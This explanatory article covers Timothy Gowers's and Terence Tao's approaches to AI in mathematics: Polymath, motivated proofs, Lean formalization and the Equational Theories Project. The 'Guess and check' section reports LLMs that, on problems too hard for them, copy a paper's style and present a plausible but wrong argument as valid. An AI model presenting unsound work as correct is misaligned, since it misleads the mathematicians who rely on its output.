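# Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao on AI-Assisted Mathematics

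## The two mathematicians and the tools in question

Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao have both won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and have both spent years working out how computers should help with mathematical research. Gowers, who is British, holds the chair of combinatorics at the Collège de France in Paris and a research professorship at Cambridge. He received the medal in 1998 for connecting functional analysis (roughly, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces) with combinatorics, the study of finite patterns and arrangements. Tao grew up in Adelaide, had a bachelor's and a master's degree at 16, and at 24 became the youngest mathematician to become a full professor at UCLA. He received the medal in 2006, and in 2014 he was one of the first five winners of the $3 million Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics, for results that Rebecca Kendall of UCLA lists under four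 branches of mathematics.

Gowers's and Tao's views on these tools carry weight because both men have worked with them, not because they have won Fields Medals. Gowers has worked on theorem-proving programs with Mohan Ganesalingam. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) describes a project that he and Tao organise to rewrite the prime number theorem and related results in a form that a computer can check. Gowers and Tao also co-authored the proof of Marton's conjecture, a statement about the structure of sets whose elements have unusually few distinct sums. At a workshop for Gowers's sixtieth birthday, Tao called him "willing to muse, to throw ideas out there" about how mathematicians might work, according to the University of Cambridge.

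### Finding, checking and understanding a proof

A proof is a series of steps that leads from what is already established to the statement being proved. Someone has to find the steps, and someone has to check that each one is valid. A person who also understands the proof sees why the statement is true, and often what else the idea might be useful for.

For most of the history of mathematics, a deep theorem came from someone who understood it, so a published proof both announced the result and demonstrated that understanding. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, traces how computers made this less reliable. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations that no person had gone through in full. In 2014 a team led by Thomas Hales finished a computer check of the whole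 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In both cases, though, people devised the strategy and one mathematician could explain it to another. Gamburd worries about proofs whose strategy no one can explain.

Long before computers, mathematicians could know that a result was true without understanding why. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an essay published in October 2026, gives the example of fifth-degree equations. Niels Abel proved that no general formula solves them. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's roots, and his explanation opened up a new field. The essay warns that a machine's proof by a huge number of separate cases may establish a fact but give little idea of why it is true.

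In an August 2026 lecture, which Gamburd summarises, Tao divides the work more finely, into five stages: generation, verification, exposition, digestion and canonicalization. The first two are finding an argument and checking it. The other three are, roughly, writing it up for readers, other mathematicians slowly absorbing it, and its settling into a standard form. Tao observes that only generation was ever an explicit goal of the community. The other stages happened alongside it because people were doing the generating.

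### What the tools do

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that has learned from vast amounts of text and produces text in response to a request. Kontorovich explains that its core is a function that takes a sequence of words and symbols and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. A chatbot picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, until it picks the signal to stop. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes true sentences from merely plausible ones. Kontorovich calculates that if each step of an argument is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps comes out right about 0.004% of the time.

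That calculation assumes a fixed error rate, but the rate has changed. In 2025 several AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and about half of them worked purely in ordinary language. Kontorovich replies that even a very low error rate leaves a problem. Suppose a system writes 100 papers a day and 99 are correct. A mathematician who wants to build on any of them must still read all 100 to find the incorrect one, and may miss it.

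An automated theorem prover has a narrower task: given a precise statement, it searches for a chain of permitted steps that ends there. People have been writing such programs for decades, with a few notable successes, including a proof of the Robbins conjecture, which had been an open problem in algebra. In *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers distinguishes the machine-oriented approach, which uses the speed and memory of computers to search further than a person could, from the human-oriented approach, in which the program copies how mathematicians find proofs. He prefers the human-oriented approach.

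Lean is a proof assistant, a language and a program that checks proofs written in it. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research to certify that computer code was free of bugs. A person or an AI system enters a proof line by line, and Lean either accepts each line or reports an error. When nothing remains to prove, it displays "No goals". Formalization means rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language, and autoformalization means using AI to do it.

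A short example shows the differences. The square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The usual proof is as follows.

- Suppose that √2 = *m*/*n*, with the fraction in lowest terms, so that *m* and *n* are not both even.
- Squaring gives *m*² = 2*n*². So *m*² is even, and therefore *m* is even, because the square of an odd number is odd.
- Write *m* = 2*k*. Then 4*k*² = 2*n*², so *n*² = 2*k*², and *n* is even too.
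- Now both numbers are even, which contradicts the first line. No such fraction exists.

An LLM can write this proof out at once, since many textbooks contain it. A theorem prover would have to reach it by search. In Lean the statement takes one line, `theorem sqrt2_irrational : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2)`, but the proof needs much more than four steps because it has to justify everything a human reader takes for granted, such as why we can assume lowest terms and why a whole number that is not of the form 2*k* is always of the form 2*k* + 1. Kontorovich, with help from the language model Claude, turned a textbook version of the argument into about 140 lines of Lean. The theorem was already in Mathlib, the shared library of formalized mathematics, so he could have cited it in one line.

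Mathlib had roughly 2 million lines in September 2025 but still covered only a small part of mathematics. Kontorovich could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them, and new mathematics was appearing faster than volunteers could formalize existing work. This backlog explains the interest in autoformalization.

Lean's guarantee covers only the statement as typed, which may not be the intended one. For example, olympiad problems often ask for the set of all whole numbers with some property. If the problem is carelessly formalized as a claim that such a set exists, the proof is trivial, because one can take the set of all whole numbers with that property. The real task is to name the set, say {1, 2, 4}, and prove that it is the right one. AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, handles this by combining all three kinds of tool. An LLM generates about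 100 possible answers, and the prover tries to prove or disprove each one in Lean, usually eliminating about 98 of them quickly.

AlphaProof also produced a simple example of a machine-found, machine-checked proof that people could barely read. Kontorovich needed the fact that the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, has absolute value at least 1 near the point 1. This is obvious to an expert, because the function grows without bound there. AlphaProof, which had been trained only on olympiad problems, produced a very long sequence of formal steps that Lean accepted but that even a Lean expert could hardly follow. Kontorovich did not mind, because he already knew why the fact was true, but people disagree about such proofs when nobody has that understanding.

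### Polymath

Gowers and Tao were trying to change how mathematicians work well before AI was useful to them. On 27 January 2009, Gowers asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. He granted that some problems suit a crowd because they split naturally into parts, such as the search for a new largest prime on thousands of idle PCs. He was more interested in asking about problems that do not naturally split into a vast number of subtasks, a question Nielsen quotes in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*

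Gowers tested open online collaboration on a real problem, finding a new and more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which was already known. The theorem concerns a version of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. It implies that if you fill any fixed fraction of the cells, however small, you cannot avoid completing a line once the number of dimensions is large enough. Anyone could follow or join the discussion on the blogs and a wiki. In a *Nature* article excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009), Gowers and Michael Nielsen name Linux and Wikipedia as models and describe the blogs and wiki as a collective short-term working memory.

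Tao was a leading participant from the start, and part of the discussion ran on his blog. In seven weeks the two blogs gathered more than 1,000 mathematical comments, and Nielsen counted 23 people who made notable contributions. The results appeared under the collective pseudonym D.H.J. Polymath, which Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) compares to Nicolas Bourbaki, the invented author under whose name a group of French mathematicians published.

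More projects followed, and ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019) counts 15 formal ones. The fifth contributed to Tao's 2015 proof of the Erdős discrepancy problem, according to SciLogs' *Doing maths on the internet*. The eighth built on Yitang Zhang's breakthrough proof that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. The group reduced that distance to 4,680 by refining Zhang's techniques, then to 246 by adding James Maynard's.

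These are real results, but "massively" overstated the scale of the collaboration. Twenty-three notable contributors is a large team for mathematics but a small one for almost any laboratory science. Tao made a similar point in 2014, when he compared Polymath's tens of participants with biology papers that had over 300 authors and physics papers that had over 2,000. He also conceded that some problems had not suited the method. Large collaborations in ordinary language are also hard to run, because someone competent has to read each contribution before anyone else can rely on it.

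### What each man expected

Gowers set out his expectations in an essay for a conference on the future of mathematics, published in 2000, with a section headed "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?" In it he imagined a conversation between a mathematician and a computer two to three decades later. The mathematician asks whether every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers up to *N* must contain three evenly spaced members, *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The computer says yes, take *d* = 0. After the mathematician corrects it, it suggests induction, which doesn't help. When asked for examples, it lists a set that avoids such triples (1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14, 28 and so on), notices that large parts of the set are shifted copies of other parts, and works out a bound from the pattern. Gowers's point was that such a machine could be very helpful without doing anything particularly clever. Kontorovich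 reread the dialogue in 2025 and found it eerily close to an ordinary session with a chatbot.

Gowers thought that machines would only help mathematicians for a time. Since 1999, he has thought it likely that computers will become better than people at proving theorems within the century, leaving mathematicians to operate the machines and look for interesting applications. The number theorist Michael Harris, who rejects that vision, notes in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that Gowers has never claimed to be happy about it.

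By 2017 Gowers had shortened his forecast. In the abstract of a Cambridge talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (Gowers, 2017), he predicted that computers would overtake people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades". The talk itself was mostly about people. Gowers worked through example problems to see how a mathematician avoids most of the possible paths, in the spirit of George Pólya's classic advice on problem-solving, but with the aim of teaching computers.

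Tao made his best-known early forecast, about how mathematical work would be organised, in November 2014, during a panel discussion among the five Breakthrough laureates. His remarks met with the most disbelief, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), even though another laureate, Maxim Kontsevich, said that we are probably not real. Tao predicted projects involving hundreds of mathematicians, with computers instead of human referees checking the results. Authors would write in a language that software could convert into formal mathematics, and would sometimes get an error message when the computer could not verify a step. Machine checking would also remove Polymath's difficulty, because nobody would need to vouch for a stranger's contribution.

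The panel also discussed Gowers's question of whether computers would surpass people at mathematics in 100 or 1,000 years. According to the paraphrased notes in experimentalmath.info's *Big Bucks for Big Breakthroughs*, Tao expected that much of the subject would still consist of humans working with computers. Kontsevich thought a computer would one day win a Fields Medal. Gowers and Tao both expected computers to matter, but they differed early on about how. Gowers expected computers to take over finding proofs, while Tao expected them to check proofs and help large teams work together.

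Neither forecast had much to do with language models, nor did other mathematicians' hopes just before those models arrived. In *What is the point of computers?*, Buzzard (2021) predicted that within ten years mathematicians would have tools to help them prove theorems, and PhD students would have databases in which to look up theorems and counterexamples.

In 2022 LLMs were little help with mathematics, and in 2023, according to Kontorovich, no AI system could earn a single point at the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and gold followed in 2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. OpenAI published ten more results in August, and on 8 September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Gamburd reports that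 later that month the company announced that a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof had passed the Lean organisations' checks by the next day, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026).

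## Gowers: programs that find proofs as people do

Gowers prefers human-oriented theorem proving because there are many valid next steps at any point in a proof, so the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the proof's length. With ten options at every step, a program that tries them all has 10²⁰ sequences to go through for a 20-step proof. Mathematicians find much longer proofs with few wrong turns. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) argued in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* that a program probably could not find long, complicated proofs unless its designers understood how people keep the search so small.

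Ganesalingam and Gowers gave an exercise about groups. In a group you can multiply any two elements and invert any one, and there is an identity element *e*. Suppose that a set *S* of elements contains *xy*⁻¹ whenever it contains *x* and *y*. The exercise is to show that if *b* is in *S*, then *b*⁻¹ is too. A program that Reiter designed in the 1970s looks for *x* and *y* in *S* with *xy*⁻¹ = *b*⁻¹. It tries *x* = *y* = *b*, tests the resulting equation in a small group, and backtracks because the equation is false. A person sees that *b* is the only element available, so there is only one way to use the rule. Using it gives *bb*⁻¹ = *e*, and using it again on *e* and *b* gives *b*⁻¹. The general lesson is to apply a hypothesis that looks essential if there is only one way to do so, even if you cannot yet see why it would help. Reiter's program lost very little time here, but they expected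 lessons like this one to matter more as problems got harder.

The best evidence against Ganesalingam and Gowers was the Robbins conjecture, which had been open for six decades when a machine-oriented prover settled it in 1996 with eight days of computing. They did not think mathematics was like chess, where brute force had beaten the grandmasters, because there seemed to be two kinds of proof. The Robbins proof is a run of fairly arbitrary steps with no sign along the way that the goal is nearer, so a huge search is the natural method. Most proofs that people find have a main difficulty, which someone gets round with an intermediate statement, usually after a few failed attempts that showed what was wrong. They also quoted Alan Bundy, a veteran of the field, who expected crude search rules to bring fast progress and then deadlock, while programs built on an understanding of proofs would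 start slowly and keep improving.

### The 2013 program

Ganesalingam and Gowers planned their program for three years and wrote it in about three weeks. It solved textbook exercises, mostly about sets with a notion of distance, all of which existing provers could solve. Their new idea was to forbid the program from doing anything that a good mathematician wouldn't do. It kept a list of hypotheses and a list of targets, and at each stage it made the first move it could from a fixed list of move types, ordered by attractiveness. It never backtracked, so it could only solve problems that an experienced person solves without backtracking.

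One exercise was to show that the overlap of two open sets is open. A set is open if, for every point in it, all points within some small distance are also in the set. The program takes a point *x* in both sets and gets a distance η that works for the first set and a distance θ that works for the second. It now needs a distance δ for the overlap. It leaves δ undecided rather than guessing a value, and continues until it finds that δ must be at most η and at most θ. It then sets δ = min{η, θ}. Each type of move has its own sentence template, so the English text follows the program's steps in order. A final pass removes repetition.

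To test the program's text, the two men asked an undergraduate and a PhD student each to write out proofs of five of the problems, without telling them why. In March 2013 Gowers posted these ten proofs and the program's five on his blog, shuffling the order for each problem, and invited readers to comment on them and mark them for clarity and style. He held back all the comments until the experiment was over. Nobody suspected that a computer had written some of the proofs, though readers usually preferred the human versions.

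Gowers then told readers that a program had produced one of the write-ups for each problem and asked them to pick it out. On the overlap problem, 628 of 1,260 voters chose correctly, while another 206 were certain that a human write-up was the program's. Over the five problems, the share of correct votes ranged from 43% to 61%, and the undergraduate's write-up always came second. Random guessing would give 33%, so readers could tell the difference to some extent. One clue was that all of the program's proofs ended with "we are done". Ganesalingam and Gowers pointed out that they did not know how many voters were mathematicians, especially after Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, linked to the poll. They concluded only that the output was not obviously a computer's.

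Readers in the first round complained that the program spelled out how it had arrived at choices such as min{η, θ}. They wanted the value announced at the start, as in a normal paper. Ganesalingam and Gowers planned to satisfy them by producing two texts, a conventional proof and a separate account of how it was discovered. Twelve years later, Gowers argued that the conventional style was holding AI back.

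### The 2022 project

In April 2022 Gowers won a grant from the Astera Institute, a private funder, to set up a group in Cambridge for about three years. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, he called the group's method "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", which means working out in detail how people do something and then programming a computer to do the same. He published a 54-page manifesto with the announcement. Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, welcomed the manifesto the same day and was pleased that a leading pen-and-paper mathematician had taken up the subject.

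The project started from the puzzle of how mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs. Alan Turing's work implies that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, there is not even a practical way to decide whether a statement has a proof of a given length. Gowers inferred that the proofs mathematicians find have some special structure that makes them findable, and he wanted to know what it was. He strongly discouraged any search that a person would not also need to do, because allowing it would mean avoiding that question.

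Gowers knew that this aim was unfashionable, and on the project's website he called it "slightly counterintuitive", since machine learning was already making an impact on theorem proving. But he thought that machine learning was weak at reasoning, learning from a few examples, carrying a skill from one task to another, and anything that needed real understanding. After readers responded to the announcement, he added a note saying that there had been progress on some of these weaknesses that he had not known about. He modestly hoped that within a few years the programs would be useful to a first-year undergraduate.

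### Guess and check

By September 2025 LLMs were much better at mathematics than Gowers had expected in 2022, and he had a theory about where they would stop improving. An early version of it may be in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024), a paper about better training data. Gowers contributed part of its section on motivated proofs. He gave the full version in *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, where he argued that the problem for AI in mathematics was more the wrong kind of data than too little data.

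Published proofs usually don't show how they were found. A definition or lemma appears without explanation and turns out, pages later, to be what the proof needs. The author may have tried ten other definitions first and learned something from each failure, but none of that is in the paper. An LLM that learns from such papers therefore picks up a method Gowers calls guess and check, in which it proposes an object, tests whether it works, and proposes another if it doesn't. He found that when a problem was too hard, the LLM would often still copy the style of a paper, introducing an unexplained object and adding a plausible but wrong argument that it worked.

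A system trained on a vast number of proofs can do a lot by guessing and checking. Gowers was often surprised by the objects that LLMs could find, although their techniques looked standard to him. He predicted that existing approaches would lead to a plateau. LLMs would be very good at questions that an expert with good instincts would find reasonably straightforward, but would struggle with research problems, which almost by definition are not straightforward for such an expert. He expected an exception when LLMs sometimes found a fairly easy argument that the experts had missed. He also warned that his view might change because the field was moving so fast.

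### A proof without rabbits

His remedy was a database of proofs that show where their ideas come from. He wanted them written in a fixed format, the structured motivated proof. He decided against asking mathematicians to describe how they found their proofs, because people forget where an idea came from within seconds, what is obvious to one person is not obvious to another, and the accounts can be more about the person than the mathematics.

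The format starts from what Gowers calls a proof-discovery state. This is a record, partway through a problem, of the questions you have asked, what you have proved, and how these are related (for example, that a positive answer to one question would give a counterexample to another). You usually focus on one question, with its own hypotheses and target. A move takes you from one state to the next, and a proof counts as structured and motivated if standard moves generate all of it. Some moves are simple logic, but Gowers also describes three more interesting kinds.

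- **Library extraction** means bringing in a known theorem. The theorem has to be an obvious one to think of in the context, and Gowers's rule of thumb is that it should be among the first things ChatGPT suggests. He told ChatGPT that he had a function *f* and wanted some *z* with *f*(*z*) = 1. Its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, so a user could bring that theorem in.
- **Choosing an object** is where most rabbits come from. You may choose something that is already in the state, or an extreme case such as the smallest or simplest example. Otherwise you put in a metavariable, which is a placeholder, carry on with the proof, and note down each property that the object will need. At the end you look for an object with all those properties.
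- **Asking a related question** usually means generalization or specialization. You might drop a hypothesis to see whether you need it, or try a special case in the hope of spotting something that works in general. You may not replace a hypothesis by a cleverly chosen weaker one, because that would be another rabbit.

A proof that the function *x*² is continuous at 3 illustrates the second kind of move. It must show that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |*x*² − 9| < ε whenever |*x* − 3| < δ. A textbook might begin "Let δ = min(1, ε/7)", and a student would have no idea where the 7 came from. With a metavariable, the proof goes as follows.

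1. Leave δ open, and suppose that |*x* − 3| < δ.
2. Factorize the target: |*x*² − 9| = |*x* − 3| · |*x* + 3|. The first factor is less than δ, so the only worry is the second.
3. The second factor is under control if *x* stays near 3. Try the simplest limit, and note down the condition δ ≤ 1. Then *x* is between 2 and 4, so |*x* + 3| < 7.
4. Now |*x*² − 9| < 7δ. This is small enough if 7δ ≤ ε, so note down a second condition, δ ≤ ε/7.
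5. All that is left is to find a positive number that is at most 1 and at most ε/7. The larger of the possible choices is δ = min(1, ε/7).

The 7 comes from choosing 1 as the limit in the third step. A limit of 2 would have given min(2, ε/8), which works just as well.

To enforce the format, Gowers's group set out to build an interface in which the user cannot type. The user can select expressions, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. A user who needs a δ has to generate it. In the prototype, an LLM carried out the moves, and nothing checked the proofs formally, since a person would always be there to catch mistakes. Gowers expected that users would still manage to slip in a rabbit, a step with no visible motivation, for example when the LLM made a brilliant suggestion that happened to work, so he planned to pay moderators. If "obvious" means whatever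 ChatGPT thinks of first, the format will let more rabbits through as ChatGPT improves.

The money came from the AI for Math Fund, backed by Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets. Gowers hoped to have the interface nearly ready by the end of 2025 and about 1,000 entries in the database by September 2027, a target he called quite ambitious. On 31 March 2026 he gave a live demonstration of a prototype built mainly by Anand Tadipatri, a member of his group. According to the University of Cambridge, he described the prototype as very preliminary and lacking many of the features it would need.

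### What the models did next

In late April or early May 2026, Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open questions from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson (Gowers, 2026, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*). If you add any two numbers from a set of *k* whole numbers, or one of them to itself, the number of different sums you can get ranges from 2*k* − 1 to *k*(*k* + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that every count in this range is possible using numbers smaller than 2*ᵏ*, and asked whether smaller numbers would do. In 17 minutes ChatGPT found a construction in which the numbers grow only like *k*², which is the best possible. It replaced the powers of 2 in Nathanson's argument with a well-known and more efficient set.

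That result fits the exception Gowers had allowed for, an easy argument that an expert had missed. The next result fits it less well. Gowers asked about sums of *h* numbers instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a method for this case, but it needed exponentially large numbers. His sets contained sequences such as 1, *m*, *m*², *m*³, which are useful because *m* copies of one member add up to the next. He wanted much smaller numbers with similar properties, but had no idea whether they existed. ChatGPT took a set *U* of fairly small numbers with almost no coincidences among their sums, and for each *u* in *U* included both *u* and *mu*. This keeps about half of the useful coincidences, and the numbers grow only like a fixed power of *k*.

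Rajagopal thought the idea was completely original, and wrote that he would have been very proud to come up with it after a week or two, whereas ChatGPT had taken less than an hour. Gowers, who had contributed no mathematics, thought the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD, though he stressed how much it owed to Rajagopal's framework. It was still clearly research, and it came less than eight months after the plateau forecast. ChatGPT's arguments were now correct, but the origin of its ideas was as obscure as ever, and Gowers found it very hard to say how it had reached even the first construction.

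In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. They included the first example of a non-sofic group (roughly, a group that finite permutations cannot approximate) and a result on how many points you need to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when every pair of points is given one of *k* colours. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the second problem solved in his lifetime. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the ten results extraordinarily impressive and tried to work out what LLMs still lacked. He reasoned that if they were better than people at everything, they were fast enough that they would already have produced a flood of results. He also noticed that in almost all of the most famous cases, such as the unit distance conjecture, the LLM had found a counterexample rather than proved a general statement.

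He was wary of making too much of this, because it is not obvious what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, he showed that a number *N* exists beyond which this always works, but nobody would say he was searching for *N*. The hard part was dealing with an arbitrary large number. The distinction therefore depends on whether the main difficulty is finding an object or handling every case. Gowers tentatively attributed the models' success to their broad knowledge and ability to make many attempts, despite a weaker "nose" than good mathematicians have for which branches of the search to ignore. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* concluded from this that the gap he had identified was not one of intelligence.

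In a September post, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) conceded that his group had been forced to accept the "bitter lesson". The phrase comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that general methods, given ever more computing power, keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. LLMs could now prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, and so, Gowers wrote, "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared". He had always known this might happen, but the speed surprised him.

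The forecast of a plateau soon proved wrong. The models reached research level while Gowers's database was still a prototype. Newer models train on their own long attempts at problems as well as on published proofs, so they do see failed guesses. This could defend part of the diagnosis, but Gowers had said that his argument largely applied to systems that learn in this way too.

### The cap-set test

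In August Gowers had also suggested that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would impress him more. A grid in *n* dimensions with three positions in each direction has 3*ⁿ* points. The problem is to find how many you can choose without having three in a line, if lines may wrap round at the edges. For years the best upper limit was only slightly below 3*ⁿ*. Then Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt reduced it to about 2.756*ⁿ* with a short argument about polynomials, which have no obvious connection with the problem. They took the idea from a paper by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, where it simply appears in the first lemma. Gowers had already mentioned this proof in 2025 as a good challenge for his database, because it is so hard to say how anyone would think of it.

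Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 papers at once in early October. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles where each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where you can satisfy nearly all the rules from those where you can satisfy hardly any, which means that doing so is almost certainly impractical for large puzzles. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. This is the kind of reaction that Gowers's test requires, although it comes from only one expert. The case is less clear on his other distinction, because a proof of NP-hardness builds a translation from one problem to another, which has a lot in common with finding an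 object.

The result of 23 November leaves no such doubt. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Leslie Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture on the same day. Under the conjecture, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for any *n* × *n* table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. A proof has to rule out every possible short calculation, so no single example would be enough. Together with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis three days earlier, this result showed that LLMs can solve famous problems without relying on counterexamples.

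None of this settles whether the models are good at judging which approaches are promising. A published proof does not show how many attempts failed before it, and a company that can afford enough attempts may get a surprising proof from a system that is bad at ruling out unpromising approaches. Gowers's research was always about how to search for a proof, which his test does not measure.

### Understanding how people do it

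Gowers still defends that research. In the September post he called understanding how people find proofs a very interesting and valuable intellectual exercise, even if LLMs can find them as black boxes, and he promised to return to the subject. This has been an aim since the project began in 2022, when he said that a program that solved only fairly easy problems, but could explain how it found the solutions, would be valuable in teaching.

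The database has lost more of its original purpose. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs* promises that it will greatly improve AI's performance in mathematics, which is much harder to argue now that models prove major conjectures without it. But Gowers also had human readers in mind. The abstract of his March talk, *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (University of Cambridge), says that unmotivated writing is a problem for anyone who wants to learn how to do research. There is now far more of it to read. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers, if and when they understood them. Gowers's moves might help them understand, since they are a way of rebuilding a finished proof so that readers can see where each idea came from. But the moves will only work on proofs that have a story, and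 some of the machines' proofs may be more like the Robbins proof.

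## Tao: language-model assistants, machine-checked proof and large teams

Gowers wanted to see where every step of a proof came from, but Tao's approach doesn't require this as long as a computer can check the step. Polymath had shown how hard it is to check strangers' work by hand. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao said that collaborations are usually limited to about five people. Lean could remove that limit by checking each contributor's proofs automatically.

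If you split a theorem into 200 small statements and write each one in Lean, a professor, a hobbyist or an LLM can try to prove any of them. You do not need to know who wrote a proof, because Lean accepts only valid ones. An LLM that is wrong nine times in ten would be a nuisance if you had to read every attempt, but Lean does the checking, so the failures use only computing time. LLMs also make Lean less laborious. In 2024 Tao thought that formalizing a proof took about ten times as long as writing it up normally, and that AI had a real chance of making formalization the quicker of the two.

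Contributors need to understand only their own piece. Tao compared this with making a smartphone, which no single person could do from raw metals. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that he thinks mathematicians love it mainly because they can work with people they have never met.

Someone still has to decide how to split a problem into pieces. Tao warned that it is much easier to reduce a hard problem to harder ones than to easier ones, and in 2024 he saw no sign that AI was better than people at finding easier ones.

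### Marton's conjecture

Marton's conjecture is about strings of 0s and 1s of a fixed length. You add two strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. A set of 1,000 long strings with no pattern has nearly 500,000 different sums. In a subspace, such as {000, 001, 010, 011}, adding any two members gives another member, so there are only as many sums as members. Katalin Marton conjectured that a set with few sums must be close to a subspace. Precisely, if a set *A* has at most *K* times as many sums as members, you can cover *A* with shifted copies of a single subspace no larger than *A*, and the number of copies is at most a constant times a fixed power of *K*. Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved this in November 2023, and showed that 2*K*¹² copies are enough.

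Tao then led a project to put the proof into Lean. The project used a blueprint, a document in ordinary language that breaks the proof into small lemmas and links each one to its Lean version. A coloured graph shows how the lemmas depend on one another and which are finished. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe how Tao posted lists of open tasks on the Lean community's chat forum. Volunteers claimed tasks first come, first served, and Tao recorded by hand who had claimed each one. Participants spent most of the first few days deciding how to express Shannon entropy, the measure of uncertainty that the proof relies on.

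More than 20 people took part, and Tao did not check their contributions line by line. They formalized the main result of the 33-page paper in three weeks, before its authors had submitted it to a journal, according to a blog post quoted in *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. A computer could then check everything in about half an hour.

Four experts had already found and understood this proof, so the project could test only proof checking and teamwork. Tao's next project started without any proofs.

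### The Equational Theories Project

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. It concerned operations, written ◇, that combine two elements of a set to give a third, as addition and multiplication do. A law is an equation that holds whichever elements you put in. The commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, is number 43 on the project's list, and the associative law, *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*) = (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z*, is number 4512. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. The project's aim was to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. There are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 such pairs.

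The commutative law does not imply the associative law. For example, NAND, an operation from computer circuits that gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, is commutative but not associative.

| NAND | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the inputs makes no difference, so NAND is commutative. But (0 NAND 0) NAND 1 = 1 NAND 1 = 0, while 0 NAND (0 NAND 1) = 0 NAND 1 = 1, so NAND is not associative, and commutativity therefore does not imply associativity. Someone can contribute this table without knowing anything about the other 22 million questions, and nobody needs to know who the contributor is.

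The same table also disproves any other implication where NAND satisfies the first law but not the second, so the project did not need 22 million separate proofs. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. With shortcuts like this, direct proofs of 10,657 implications gave all 8,178,279 true ones (including each law implying itself). Another 586,925 Lean results covered the 13,855,357 false ones. The answers were complete by 14 April 2025.

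More than fifty people from different countries and professions contributed, including Anand Tadipatri, the main builder of Gowers's prototype. A script now processed task claims, which Tao had handled by hand for Marton's conjecture.

Most of the questions were easy for a computer, but perhaps two dozen needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest was showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817, which took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Tao and his colleagues also asked which implications hold for finite sets, and nobody could settle one of those questions or its mirror image.

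LLMs played only a modest part in this. They wrote initial code for the project's web pages and completed lines of Lean. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every question about what law 3523 implies. On most of the difficult questions, Bolan and colleagues found that LLMs suggested nothing useful that the participants could not already propose. Conventional automated theorem provers contributed far more. A small neural network, not an LLM, learned to predict the answers with 99.7% accuracy, but it got about 66,000 wrong and produced no proofs.

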